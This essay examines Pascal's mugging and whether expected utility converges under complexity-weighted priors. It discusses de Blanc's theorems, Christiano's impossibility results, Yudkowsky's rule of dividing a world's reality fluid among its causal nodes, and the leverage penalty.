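Complexity weights are uneven in the same way. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so most numbers with a trillion digits need programs of more than three trillion bits, and worlds with those populations have almost no weight. A few numbers of that size, such as 10 to the power of a trillion, have very short programs. The average weight across all numbers about the size of n can therefore be far below 1/n, even if n itself has a short description and a weight far above 1/n. Another commenter replies that 3↑↑↑3 is much more likely than most numbers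 near it.

Choosing a different universal computer can't make this sum converge. By the invariance theorem, that choice changes each weight by at most a fixed factor, and the populations 3↑↑1, 3↑↑2, 3↑↑3 and so on outgrow every fixed factor. This addresses one reader's question about whether 3↑↑↑3 only looks simple because someone happened to invent a notation for it.

Stopping at some largest world doesn't help much either. If the list above ends at n = 5, the total is finite, but the last world contributes almost all of it. 3↑↑5 is so large that the number of its digits is itself a number with trillions of digits. The agent would do whatever was best in the largest world it considered, and considering one more world could reverse its decision.

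Comparing acts by their differences is more promising, but the differences also diverge. If paying the stranger changes nothing in some world, we can leave out its inhabitants, however many there are, so only the weighted number of people the act affects has to be finite. That number is infinite, because there are also short programs for worlds in which paying affects everybody, including a version of the stranger's world for each population on the list.

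### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc, one of the friends who had discussed the mugging with Yudkowsky, proved a general result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). His agent chooses a number to feed into an unknown environment, which returns another number, and the agent's utility depends on what comes back. The theorem has three main assumptions:

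- The agent considers every computable function that fits the inputs and outputs it has seen so far.
- It gives each of these hypotheses a positive probability, and a computable function sets a positive lower limit on those probabilities.
- Its utility function is computable.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of an input the agent hasn't tried converges if and only if the utility function is bounded, meaning that utility always stays between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum.

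Diminishing returns, where extra people still add value but less and less of it, don't stop the sum from diverging. Suppose 3↑↑n people are worth only n units. Going from 3 units to 4 then takes an increase from 7.6 trillion people to a number with trillions of digits. But a world with 3↑↑(3↑↑n) people also has a short program, and it is worth 3↑↑n units, so the sum diverges as before.

The same trick works for any computable utility function with no upper limit. For each n, a program can go through the possible outputs one by one until it finds one worth at least 4ⁿ, and return it. The search always succeeds because utility has no upper limit. The program has a fixed part plus about 2 log₂ n bits for n, so for some constant c, its complexity-weighted contribution is at least 2⁻ᶜ × 4ⁿ/n², which grows without limit as n increases. If utility has an upper limit but no lower one, searching for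 ever worse outputs gives the same problem with the sign reversed.

This argument uses the complexity weights, but De Blanc's own proof also covers weights that fall much faster. Put all the hypotheses in a numbered list, and let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x gives for the chosen input. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure the most that programs of a given size can do before they stop. No computable function F can stay above B from some point on. If one did, we could raise its early values so that it was above B everywhere, and then write a program that works out its own position m in the list and returns F(m). B(m) would then be at least F(m), which contradicts F being above B everywhere.

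However drastically we shrink the weights by a computable rule, infinitely many hypotheses will still produce outputs extreme enough to compensate. Each of these contributes more than 1 or less than −1 to the sum, so the sum can't converge, because that would require its terms to shrink towards zero.

A computable penalty on the length of a program therefore can't fix the problem. The penalty has to depend on what the program does, such as how many people it produces or how long it runs. Schmidhuber's speed prior is an example, and a commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* points out that it violates de Blanc's assumption about a computable lower bound. In Schmidhuber's sampling procedure, a program of l bits that reads them all at the start and runs for t steps has a probability of about 2 × 4⁻ˡ/t. A world with N people takes at least N steps to compute, so its population times its probability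 is at most 2 × 4⁻ˡ. If the programs form a prefix code, the sum of these amounts is finite. However, the speed prior doesn't suit Tegmark's multiverse, where nothing has to compute the worlds.

Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended his result to agents that interact with an environment over time and whose utility depends on everything they perceive. If such a utility function is computable and unbounded, and the agent's prior is something like the universal distribution, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies. De Blanc suggests avoiding this by having the agent care about something other than its own perceptions, consider fewer hypotheses, or use an uncomputable utility function. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest choice, since the sum then always converges.

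The theorem doesn't cover agents that care about something other than perceptions, but they can face the same problem. For someone who wants to help people in distant universes, the sum over worlds with 3↑↑n people still diverges.

De Blanc's example of an uncomputable utility function values a sequence of perceptions at the length of its shortest program. He says this function is unbounded but has a finite expectation, which can't be right for the complexity weights used here. There are 2ᴸ strings of L bits, and most have a shortest program of about L bits or more. A program can list L and then the string itself, so together these strings have a weight of at least a constant times 1/L². Multiplying this weight by a value of about L gives a contribution of at least a constant times 1/L, and the sum of 1/L over all L is infinite. For the expectation to be finite, the prior would have to fall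 more steeply.

### Christiano's impossibility results

It would be easy to blame the universal distribution for all this, or the idea of measuring value with numbers. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano showed that a similar problem arises without either. He starts with an agent that prefers some lotteries to others, and doesn't assume that a utility function lies behind its preferences. He doesn't even assume that it can compare every pair of lotteries, or that its preferences are transitive. He proves that no preferences can meet three conditions:

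- **Antisymmetry:** the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. More exactly, the agent would give up any outcome in the series for an even chance of the next one, with some fixed baseline outcome if it loses.
- **Dominance:** if we replace every prize in a lottery with something the agent prefers, the agent prefers the new lottery. This holds even if there are infinitely many prizes, and the replacements can be lotteries themselves.

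The contradiction arises for an agent whose only goal is to save as many lives as possible on average. The baseline is saving nobody, and the series is saving 1, 3, 9, 27 people and so on. The agent prefers an even chance of saving three people to saving one for certain, because the gamble saves 1.5 people on average. Now suppose the agent has a lottery with the prizes in the first column, and we replace each prize with the gamble in the third.

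| Lives saved | Probability | Preferred replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | Even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | Even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | Even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | Even chance of 0 or 27 |
| and so on | | |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the agent prefers the new lottery. But each replacement has a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, so the new lottery still saves nobody with probability 1/2. It saves one person with probability 1/4, three people with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the lottery we started with, so the agent prefers it to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

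This proof rearranges only the probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1, so their order makes no difference. Rearranging other infinite sums can produce nonsense, and one reader suspected that this had happened here.

A second version of the argument uses outcomes that alternate between good and bad, with values of +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, and again with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair is bad on average. The first pair contributes 0.5 − 0.75, or −0.25. If we instead leave the first on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, every group is good on average. The first two groups contribute 0.5 and 0.375. This version needs only a limited form of dominance, in which a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than doing nothing is itself worse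 than doing nothing, and likewise for better. An agent who accepts this has to say that the same lottery is both worse and better than doing nothing.

These results are about lotteries, but we can also read the probabilities as weights of worlds that all exist. One multiverse might have half its weight in worlds where nobody is saved, a quarter in worlds where one person is saved, and so on. If only the weight of each kind of world matters, the first argument implies that this multiverse is better than itself. For coexisting worlds, though, dominance relies on something like separability, because it assumes that improving each share of reality must improve the whole. Someone who rejects separability can therefore resist the argument for coexisting worlds and still accept dominance for lotteries.

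Christiano thinks the easiest response is to deny that utilities are unbounded, but he notes that unboundedness is a claim about what we want, so we may not be free to deny it. The alternatives he considers also have problems. We could say that infinitely good prospects can't be compared with one another. But then, if our prospects are already infinitely good, we would have no reason to prefer doubling the probability of every good world. We could also ignore very small probabilities. But a probability large enough to count on its own may become too small when we mix two lotteries, so even a finite mixture could reverse our preferences.

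Some of Christiano's critics object to the lottery because it has infinitely many prizes. They would allow unbounded values as long as extremely good and bad outcomes are improbable enough. This position is consistent, but it can't be combined with complexity weights if value is computable. De Blanc's theorem shows that the agent's own prior then already contains a lottery of the kind they reject, so they would have to change the prior.

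A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* thinks we should change the utility function rather than the prior. Probabilities should match reality as closely as possible, so we shouldn't adjust them just because a calculation of value gives bad results. A utility function is supposed to express our preferences, so if it recommends acts that we reject on reflection, we have some reason to think we wrote it down wrongly. This objection has some force against anyone who regards reality fluid as a fact about worlds, but less if the weights express how much an agent cares, because they are then part of its preferences too.

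The same commenter considers leaving both alone and changing the rule that combines them. An agent could judge each act by its median result instead of its average, which would make remote possibilities harmless. But suppose one gamble offers a 51% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 49% chance of losing 3↑↑↑3 units, while another offers a 51% chance of nothing and a 49% chance of gaining 3↑↑↑3 units. The agent would choose the first, because its median is 1 and the median of the second is 0. Yudkowsky prefers to correct the weights, either by dividing each world's weight among its parts or by giving a lower probability to having so much influence.

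### Logical uncertainty and reality fluid

Another comment in the thread attributes the failure to additivity. Its writer advises against using numbers like 3↑↑↑3 in either probabilities or utilities, because they make so many familiar assumptions fail. The writer's preferences about a Tegmark-style multiverse would normally be "a linear combination of my preferences for its subcomponents", but this stops being true when the calculation includes 3↑↑↑3, and independence no longer looks convincing either. The writer then has to distinguish logical uncertainty from "at least one type of reality fluid".

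The comment gives no argument for blaming additivity rather than the weights. It also treats independence and additivity as if they fail together, although an agent can accept independence without accepting additivity. But the last remark is important, as an example shows.

You might reasonably give a probability of 1/2 to some digit of pi being even if nobody has calculated that digit. But pi is a mathematical constant, so the digit is the same in every world, including worlds where space is curved and the circles people draw have a different ratio of circumference to diameter. The probability therefore can't mean that the digit is even in half of all worlds. If the digit is odd, worlds where it is even have no weight because there are none. By contrast, the many-worlds interpretation gives each outcome of a quantum coin toss half the weight.

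Logical uncertainty can also change without any new evidence about which world you are in. Yudkowsky imagines accepting some axioms and giving a theorem X a probability of 50% because he can't tell whether it follows from them. Then somebody shows him a lemma Y that seems likely to be true and makes X obvious, and he gives 90% to X and Y together. An ideal reasoner could never give X and Y together a higher probability than X alone. Yudkowsky has only learned more about what his axioms imply, and the weight of each world is unchanged.

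If value is linear, an agent can ignore the difference between these two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one machine will save a hundred people in every world if the digit of pi is even, and nobody if it is odd. Another will save a hundred people in every branch where a quantum coin lands heads, but nobody in the others. If the weights add up to 1, the first machine has a 50% chance of saving a weighted total of 100 people, while the second is certain to save a weighted total of 50. A linear agent therefore values both machines at 50 people saved.

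Now suppose that utility is the square root of the weighted total. The first machine scores half the square root of 100, which is 5, while the second scores the square root of 50, or about 7.1. The agent should choose the quantum coin, because it guarantees that half of reality will go well.

In general, let pⱼ be the probability of logical possibility j, wᵢ the weight of part i, and vᵢⱼ the value of that part if j is true. The agent's expected utility is

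Σⱼ pⱼ × f(Σᵢ wᵢvᵢⱼ)

where f turns the weighted total for the whole multiverse into utility. The inner sum is over things that exist together, and the outer sum is over possibilities of which only one is true. Independence supports the outer sum. If f is linear, we can merge the two sums, and the p's and w's appear only as products. Otherwise we have to know which numbers are probabilities and which are weights.

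The commenter writes "at least one type", which also leaves open whether quantum branches, copies of a person and whole mathematical structures all have the same kind of weight. If f isn't linear, an agent might care about spreading value across branches but not across copies, and would need a separate rule for each. The commenter hasn't worked out such rules. When a problem involves numbers like 3↑↑↑3, the commenter stops calculating consequences and falls back on moral rules and ideas of virtue, but is "very unhappy with this answer".

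## What is each part worth if a world's reality is divided among its parts?

At the end of *Pascal’s Muggle*, Yudkowsky describes a multiverse in which value can add up to a finite total even when some worlds are unimaginably large. Each world gets its complexity weight and divides it equally among its causal nodes. If the world's shortest program is K bits long and it has n nodes, each node gets a share of

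2⁻ᴷ / n

For example, a world with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. If it has four nodes, each gets 1/4,096. A world with a program of the same length and a million nodes has the same total weight, but each node gets about a billionth. A world with 3↑↑↑3 nodes can still have a short program and a substantial weight, but each node gets only one part in 3↑↑↑3 of that weight.

To value the whole multiverse, multiply the local value of every node by its share and add up the results. If vᵢⱼ is the local value of node j in world i, then

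V = Σᵢ Σⱼ (2^(−Kᵢ) / nᵢ) × vᵢⱼ

All the nodes in a world have the same share, so we can take it outside the inner sum. What remains is the sum of the world's local values divided by the number of its nodes, which is their average. Writing aᵢ for that average gives

V = Σᵢ 2^(−Kᵢ) × aᵢ

Suppose a world of weight 1/4 has four nodes, worth 10, 10, 0 and −4. Their average is 4, so the world contributes 1. Another world has weight 1/8 and a thousand nodes, each worth 4. It contributes only 0.5, although its nodes' values add up to 4,000 and the smaller world's add up to 16.

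### Why the sum converges

Suppose no node has a local value above B or below −B. The average in every world then also lies between −B and B, so world i contributes at most 2^(−Kᵢ) × B in either direction. Adding up these limits gives

|V| ≤ B × Σᵢ 2^(−Kᵢ) ≤ B

because, by Kraft's inequality, the complexity weights add up to at most 1. The contributions have a finite sum even if we ignore their signs, so the order in which we add them doesn't matter.

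This solves the problem with the worlds of 3↑↑n people. Suppose each person is one node with a value of 1, there are no other nodes, and world n has a weight of 2⁻ᶜ/n². Before the division, the contributions of these worlds grew without limit. Now the average value per node is 1 in every world, so the contributions, leaving out the constant 2⁻ᶜ, are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64.

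We still need the complexity weights. If every world had the same weight and an average value of 1, infinitely many worlds would have an infinite total value, no matter how many parts each world's share was divided among. Yudkowsky makes the same point about probabilities. If there were a 1/N chance of saving N people for every N from 3↑↑↑3 upwards, each possibility would add one expected life, so the expected total would be infinite.

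The result is consistent with de Blanc's theorem that expected utility converges only if utility is bounded. Averaging bounds utility by giving every world a value between −B and B.

The proof doesn't show that local value has a limit, though. One commenter imagines a mugger who offers a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. If one node could contain that much value, the averages could grow as fast as the populations did before, and the sum could diverge again. A reply in the thread is that such a moment would need a brain running on something like 3↑↑↑3 atoms, so it would be spread over a vast number of nodes, each with a modest value.

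That is plausible for minds like ours, where more experience generally takes more physical activity. But Level IV includes worlds with very different physics, and the division rule doesn't determine how much value one event can hold. Someone who thinks value per node has no limit needs another solution.

### The mugger's offer

We can now apply the rule to the stranger who wants five dollars. The following derivation is original and doesn't come from Yudkowsky's post.

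World A is an ordinary world in which the mugger is lying. It has n₀ nodes, of which m₀ are in your situation, and each of those loses c by paying. In world B, the mugger is honest, and paying gives u to a fraction f of the nodes. B's shortest program is d bits longer than A's.

Nobody who hears the offer can tell which world they are in, so one policy has to cover both worlds. As in updateless choice, the agent judges each policy by the original weights of the worlds. For simplicity, we assume the policy doesn't change the program lengths or the numbers of nodes, and we ignore the five dollars that somebody loses in B.

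If everyone in your situation pays, the average value in A falls by m₀c/n₀. If B has n₁ nodes, then f × n₁ of them gain u each, so its average rises by f × n₁ × u / n₁, which is just fu. With K as the length of A's program, paying is better if

2^(−(K+d)) × fu > 2⁻ᴷ × m₀c/n₀

Cancelling 2⁻ᴷ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

d < log₂(n₀fu / (m₀c))

As a rough example, if A has one node for each of the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and only one node is in your situation, then paying is better if d is less than about 266 + log₂(fu/c).

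The size of B no longer appears in the expression. The mugger helps a fraction f of the nodes in his world, and it makes no difference whether that world has a googolplex of nodes or 3↑↑↑3. A bigger number can even weaken his offer, because d is larger when the number takes more bits to specify.

One commenter finds it odd that a rule of this kind could make you more willing to pay for fewer lives. Another compares the offer to a request for a loan. You might believe someone who borrows ten dollars and promises to repay it tomorrow, but not someone who promises all the money in the world. At some point, the probability of repayment falls faster than the promised amount grows.

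You should still pay in some cases. Suppose one node in a thousand benefits, and each gains a million times as much as you lose. Then fu/c is 1,000, which raises the threshold to about 276 bits. If B's program is 1,000 bits long and A's is 600, the difference is 400 bits and you should refuse. If A's is 800, the difference is 200 bits and you should pay.

Nobody knows the real difference, which also depends on the choice of universal computer. In the earlier example, switching computers changed the relative lengths of two programs by 300 bits. A similar change here could reverse the decision.

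The threshold is so high because the rule divides losses as well as gains. In A, your loss falls on one node out of 10⁸⁰, so it has almost no effect on the average. If ten billion people in A heard the same offer from liars, their combined loss from paying would be ten billion times as large, and the threshold would fall by about 33 bits. Making A larger would not change the threshold if the proportion of people in your situation stayed the same.

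World B might also have a short program, because simple laws could produce a vast universe in which beings with the mugger's powers occasionally evolve, just as a short program might produce ours. In that case d could be close to zero, but f might be tiny, because very little of that universe would depend on whether people like you paid. If d is zero, paying is better only if fu is more than 10⁻⁸⁰ times c.

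A full calculation would cover many versions of B, including some in which paying the stranger kills people. Before the division, harmful worlds could cancel helpful ones only if the two matched almost exactly. With the division, a rough match has a modest effect. If the harmful worlds had the same stakes as the helpful ones and 90% of their weight, the expected benefit of paying would fall by a factor of ten and the threshold by about 3.3 bits.

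### The cost of taking averages

The total is still linear in the local values. Making one node better by 1 unit raises V by that node's share, whatever the other nodes are worth. But the share depends on how many nodes the world has. Adding nodes reduces the weight of each existing node, so it can make a world worse without harming anybody.

Suppose a world has n lives worth 1 each, one per node, and nothing else. Now add n more lives worth 0.5 each. The new people have good lives and take nothing from the others, and the total value rises from n to 1.5n. But the average falls from 1 to 0.75, so the world has become worse by the division rule.

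The reverse happens with bad lives. If the original lives are worth −1 each, adding the same number of lives worth −0.5 each raises the average to −0.75, so under the rule, it is an improvement to create people whose lives are all worse than nothing.

These are familiar objections to average utilitarianism, the view that a population is as good as the average welfare of its members. A commenter under *Pascal’s Muggle* notices the resemblance and is a little surprised by it. Average utilitarianism divides the value by the size of the population, whereas Yudkowsky divides the weight by the size of the world. It makes no difference to the product:

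(2⁻ᴷ / n) × v = 2⁻ᴷ × (v / n)

Another commenter proposes deliberately making value a per-person quantity, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. The commenter suggests that people already think a little like this, since they protect a species more when it's endangered, but admits not having thought through the consequences. The examples above are among those consequences, and dividing the weights instead wouldn't avoid them.

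The division rule differs from ordinary average utilitarianism in two ways. It averages within each world and then adds up the weighted averages, so creating happy people in one world doesn't dilute happiness in another. It also averages over all nodes, including lifeless ones, which greatly changes what the rule implies we should do.

Suppose a world has 1,000 nodes, of which 100 are lives worth 1 each and 900 are lifeless. Its average is 0.1. If somebody turns 100 of the lifeless nodes into lives worth 0.5, the number of nodes stays the same and the average rises to 0.15. So under this rule, adding people doesn't in itself lower a world's value if they are made from matter that already exists. As long as the number of nodes in a world is constant, the rule ranks acts exactly as a simple total would.

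Lifeless nodes dilute the value of the living ones. A world with 10 lives worth 1 each and 90 lifeless nodes has an average value of 0.1 per node. Adding another 100 lifeless nodes halves the average to 0.05, so each life counts for half as much even though nothing in it has changed. This happens even if the new nodes are so far away that nobody ever finds out about them.

Nodes are events, so extra time can dilute value, just as extra space can. Suppose a universe continues after everyone in it has died, and this lifeless period contains a million times as many events as everything before it. The universe's average value is then about a million times lower than if it had ended with the last living thing. If the lives were good on balance, ending early would be a great improvement under the rule, even though it would benefit nobody.

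Dilution also has strange effects if the shares determine which observer you should expect to be. One commenter works through a version in which each program divides its weight among the steps it takes to run. Once you account for your evidence, a world's weight is proportional to its complexity weight multiplied by the fraction of its steps that belong to observers with that evidence. The rule therefore favors worlds densely packed with such observers over mostly empty ones like ours.

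Suppose such observers take up one part in 10⁴⁰ of a sparse world and one part in 10¹⁰ of a world full of computers running simulations. If the two programs were equally long, the simulated observers would have 10³⁰ times as much weight. The second program would have to be about 100 bits longer to cancel this advantage. The commenter concludes that, by this measure, there seems to be good reason to doubt that our surroundings are what they appear to be.

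Even if we take them at face value, the commenter expects the measure to give more weight to universes where civilisations rarely spread into space. Civilisations that spread would use steps that could otherwise have gone to observers like us. Histories in which something repeatedly returns civilisations to the Stone Age would also get more weight, because they would contain many periods like ours.

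However, a universe gets no advantage just from being large. This avoids the conclusion of the "presumptuous philosopher", who is certain that the larger of two possible universes is real because it contains more observers. Yudkowsky had said he worried that his proposal might imply something crazy about such problems, and the commenter's examples give some support to that worry.

### Who or what should receive a share?

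If only people received shares, lifeless matter such as a galaxy of empty rock would not dilute how much anybody counted. But creating people from existing matter would now dilute everyone else's share, so the average-utilitarian problem would return in full.

Dividing a world's reality among whole people also has a problem with very long lives. A commenter imagines a man on television who claims to speak for the beings who run our world as a simulation. He says you will get an enormous number of years of happiness if you send him five dollars, and as many years of pain if you don't. Only one person's fate is at stake, so dividing the weight among people wouldn't make the threat smaller. If each year of pain is equally bad, the local value of a person has no limit, and the convergence proof fails.

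The thread's answer is that every moment of thought has to happen somewhere in the network of causes and effects, so a person who lives for 3↑↑↑3 years occupies at least 3↑↑↑3 causal nodes, each with only a tiny share of the world's reality.

Causal nodes also work better for agents who value something other than people. Another commenter asks how the rule would apply to an agent who only wants paperclips, since paperclips aren't observers and couldn't receive a person's share. If causal nodes receive the shares, the events that make up a paperclip have weight like any other events. The agent would then value the measure of paperclips instead of their number, and the total would again have a limit.

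It's less clear what counts as one node. The commenter's version gives shares to the steps of a program, which can at least be counted. The commenter describes a computer that runs all possible programs at once and spends a fraction 2⁻ˡ of its time on each program of l bits. If a program stops after t steps, it starts again. In the long run, each step gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ/t of the computer's time, which is the share the division rule would give it.

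The commenter then asks whether "giant" observers, who take many steps to compute, should count for more than "midget" ones. Suppose two people in the same simulated world have exactly the same experience, but one runs on inefficient software that takes a hundred times as many steps. That person gets a hundred times as much weight, which seems wrong if we think that how much someone counts depends on what their life is like.

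Physical events don't come with an obvious unit either. The world with 10 lives worth 1 each and 90 lifeless nodes has an average value of 0.1 per node. Suppose we describe it in more detail, so that each living node becomes two. If both halves have the same value as the original node, the average rises to 20/110, or about 0.18. If each has half the value, the average falls to 10/110, or about 0.09. The world's value therefore depends on how we describe it, even when the world itself stays the same.

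Quantum weights don't have this problem. Yudkowsky uses them as a precedent for dividing reality fluid, and they support the idea that a conserved total can split into shares, but not that the shares are equal. When one of two quantum branches splits in two, the other keeps its weight. If every branch had an equal share, the other's share would fall from a half to a third. Dilution therefore comes from counting nodes, which is the part of Yudkowsky's rule that the quantum precedent doesn't support.

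A commenter objects to the idea that reality is conserved, because if a fixed amount keeps splitting as new branches form, our experiences must be getting exponentially less real, which seems obviously wrong. The reply is that this is like arguing that the Earth can't be moving because we don't feel a strong wind. Multiplying all the quantum amplitudes by the same number changes nothing that anyone could observe, so there is no reason a shrinking share should feel like anything. This answers the objection well, but it also means that we can't tell by introspection whether a particular way of dividing the shares is correct.

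### Worlds with infinitely many nodes

Equal shares are impossible in a world with infinitely many nodes, for the same reason that an infinite list of worlds can't have equal weights. Yudkowsky therefore says that his proposal requires either that only programs with finitely many nodes exist, or that some measure divides a finite amount of reality fluid among infinitely many nodes and gives every moment of experience a definite relative amount.

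The finite option would exclude an infinite Level I space and a universe that goes on forever, including many with very short programs. It is also stricter than Tegmark's restriction to computable structures, which still allows infinite ones such as the whole numbers with addition. A sum that behaves badly for infinite worlds is at best a weak reason to think there aren't any.

The other option is to give the nodes unequal shares. The first moment could get half of the world's weight, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. These shares have a finite total, but they make later people count for almost nothing just because they live later. A different series could apply to another world, and the programs of the two worlds don't determine which series is right.

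Averaging the value of the first N nodes and letting N grow would preserve something like equality, but the average may not converge. Suppose the first node is worth 1, the next two are worth 0, the next four are worth 1, the next eight are worth 0, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The running average then keeps swinging between one third and about two thirds.

Even when the average converges, choosing actions by it has strange results. In an infinite world, saving a million people would change only finitely many nodes, so the long-run average would stay exactly the same. An agent who cared only about that average would have no reason to save them.

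The convergence proof also works with unequal shares. If the shares in world i are non-negative and add up to 2^(−Kᵢ), and every local value is between −B and B, the world contributes at most 2^(−Kᵢ) × B in either direction. The sum would therefore also converge under a rule that gives larger shares to nodes with shorter descriptions, so convergence is no reason to prefer equal shares.

### Does a consistent model support the rule?

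Yudkowsky introduced the divided multiverse because he wanted to combine the complexity weights with the leverage penalty, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that you have at most about a 1/N chance of being uniquely placed to affect N others. The two ideas seemed unrelated, so they might have contradicted each other. In logic, claims are consistent if they have a model, meaning a possible structure in which all of them are true. Yudkowsky offered the divided multiverse as a model for these two.

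The first objection in the thread is that the proposal is a patch. The commenter argues that if our best theory of knowledge and our best theory of decisions together give absurd results, at least one of the theories is wrong, and we should find out which. Yudkowsky replies that he would be more worried if he couldn't picture a multiverse in which the combination was true. He adds that whether such a multiverse is plausible is a separate problem.

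Other commenters object to drawing conclusions about reality from a theory of decisions. One points out that evolution gave us no reason to have values that make sense of saving 3↑↑↑3 people. The commenter thinks it would be odd to adjust our reasoning until it gave intuitive answers about such numbers, then infer from it what the universe must be like. Yudkowsky answers that the only constraint is convergence, and that it is "at least plausible" that reality has to converge too.

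This answer is weak if the weights are supposed to be facts about the world. A divergent sum is a serious problem for someone trying to make a decision, but that doesn't mean reality has to be arranged to avoid it. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says our map may need convergence even if the territory doesn't.

Another commenter dismisses Level IV as untestable and therefore useless for deciding how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. Yudkowsky replies that he wasn't endorsing Level IV, only claiming that some version of it, once its details were filled in, would make the combined probabilities match how often things really happen.

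A third participant then says the model might show (a) only that the combined rule is consistent, or (b) also that it arises fairly naturally, which would make it more believable. Yudkowsky says he means "More a than b", because the rule still feels "pretty unnatural" to him.

This is a sensible retreat, because consistency is a low standard. We could give a world's whole weight to its first node, or give even-numbered nodes twice as much as odd-numbered ones, and each of these rules would have a model too. As another commenter says, almost any two theories can be made compatible with a suitable correction factor, so the question is what justifies the correction. The divided multiverse shows that the sum can be made finite consistently, but it gives us little reason to think that reality works that way.

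An agent who isn't sure of the division rule can still face the original problem. One commenter describes a world where people can build hypercomputers, machines that can do more than any ordinary computer, and use them to run arbitrarily many happy lives. Each life is just as real and valuable however many there are. The commenter thinks such a world is very improbable, but that the number of lives could make up for this.

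The assumption that each of the lives is just as real however many there are denies the division rule. Suppose an agent gives 99% credence to the rule and 1% to the view that every node in a world gets the world's whole complexity weight. If the agent measures value on the same scale under both views, the less likely view determines every decision, because 1% of a divergent sum still diverges. To avoid this, the agent would need to be certain of the division rule or find some other way to limit the influence of rival views.

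When the commenter pressed the point that almost any action would then have a cosmically large expected payoff, Yudkowsky conceded that it "does sound like a problem". He had originally called the question semi-open in his post, but changed this to "wide-open" after another commenter argued that even a correct proposal would need much better arguments before anyone could rely on it.

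## Is a small share of reality the same as a small chance of being important?

Yudkowsky came to the division rule from a claim about probability. Robin Hanson had suggested that the mugger's story is unlikely because of the position it puts you in. If one person's choice decides the fate of N people, nearly everybody in that world is one of the N rather than the chooser. So under this "leverage penalty", your chance of being the chooser is at most about 1/N before you look at any evidence.

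One commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* thinks the penalty is just ordinary probability, correctly applied. Suppose an infallible oracle says there are seven chances in a billion that aliens will arrive next year and appoint a human Overlord of Earth. The aliens could pick any of about seven billion people, so your own chance of becoming Overlord is only one in a billion billion. The commenter thinks the mugger's claim works the same way, and that we forgot to divide by the number of people who could have been chosen.

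People often share responsibility, so Yudkowsky supposes that at most ten people can be responsible for any decisive event, and that at most ten such events can settle any one person's fate. At most a hundred people are then responsible for each person's fate.

Now count the pairs that consist of one responsible person and one person whose fate they decide. A world of M people has at most 100M such pairs. If a fraction q of the population each decide X fates, they account for q × M × X pairs, so

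qMX ≤ 100M, and therefore q ≤ 100/X

For example, at most one person in ten thousand can decide the fates of a million others. The same count works for causal nodes.

This argument fails if M is infinite. If infinitely many people stood in a row, the first could decide the fates of the first googolplex, the second those of the next googolplex, and so on. Everyone would then have enormous leverage, even though only one person decides each fate. Yudkowsky replies that if the problem arises only with infinity, infinity may be the cause.

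Hanson says in the comments that Yudkowsky hasn't misunderstood him, though Hanson hadn't thought much about the idea. He agrees that it seems to deal with the basic problem, but expects people to come up with more cases that challenge it.

### The Muggle who can't change his mind

In the first such case, which is Yudkowsky's own, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of people for five dollars. The man he asks refuses, because he thinks he has only a one-in-a-googolplex chance of being able to help that many people. The stranger then tears open the sky to reveal an image of himself at a keyboard with a green button that would save everyone. The man still refuses. He now accepts that the stranger has astonishing powers, but not that paying him would save a googolplex of people.

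No experience could persuade him. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, he would need about 3.3 googol bits of evidence. If his senses delivered a million bits a second for a century, and each bit had a one-in-a-trillion chance of error, the evidence could favour a hypothesis by at most about 10^(4 × 10¹⁶) to 1. Yudkowsky's limit is higher, at 10^(10²⁶) to 1, but still far below a googolplex, which is 10^(10¹⁰⁰). Long before the evidence got that strong, it would be more likely that the man's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the whole scene.

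A commenter points out that probability theory doesn't strictly rule out being persuaded. If you decided in advance that a hole in the sky had almost no chance of appearing unless the stranger was honest, seeing one would be enough. But you would have to be absurdly confident that you'd never hallucinate one.

The story then moves to a physics institute, where a colleague shows the man simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects them because they imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people. Humanity might destroy itself first, so people alive today would have influence over all those lives, and under his prior, nobody can have that much influence.

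Another commenter objects that physicists judge a theory by whether it fits the data and predicts new results, not by how many people it might affect. The commenter says the man's logic would force us to reject Archimedes on buoyancy, since his discovery led to ships and naval battles that affected billions of people. A reply in the thread deals with Archimedes, though not with the dark energy equations, by pointing out that a factor of ten billion is tiny compared with the evidence of seeing something float in a bathtub.

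### Paying for the evidence

Yudkowsky later noticed that the man's beliefs don't require him to keep his money. Let the prior be 1/N, and suppose the scene in the sky is L times more likely if the stranger is honest than if he isn't. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that he is honest becomes

L / (L + N − 1)

Multiplying by the N lives at stake gives the expected number saved:

NL / (L + N − 1)

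When N is much larger than L, this is almost exactly L. Suppose the evidence is a billion to one.

| Lives promised | Probability that he is honest | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | about 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 50% | about 500 million |
| 1 billion billion | 1 in a billion | about 1 billion |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 1 billion in 3↑↑↑3 | about 1 billion |

Past a certain point, the stranger can make his offer more attractive only by providing better evidence, not by naming a larger number.

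Because of this, the man hands over the five dollars though he is almost certain that it will save nobody, and the physicist acts on equations that he still thinks are false. Yudkowsky calls the reasoning "a bit suspicious" but prefers it to ignoring the sky.

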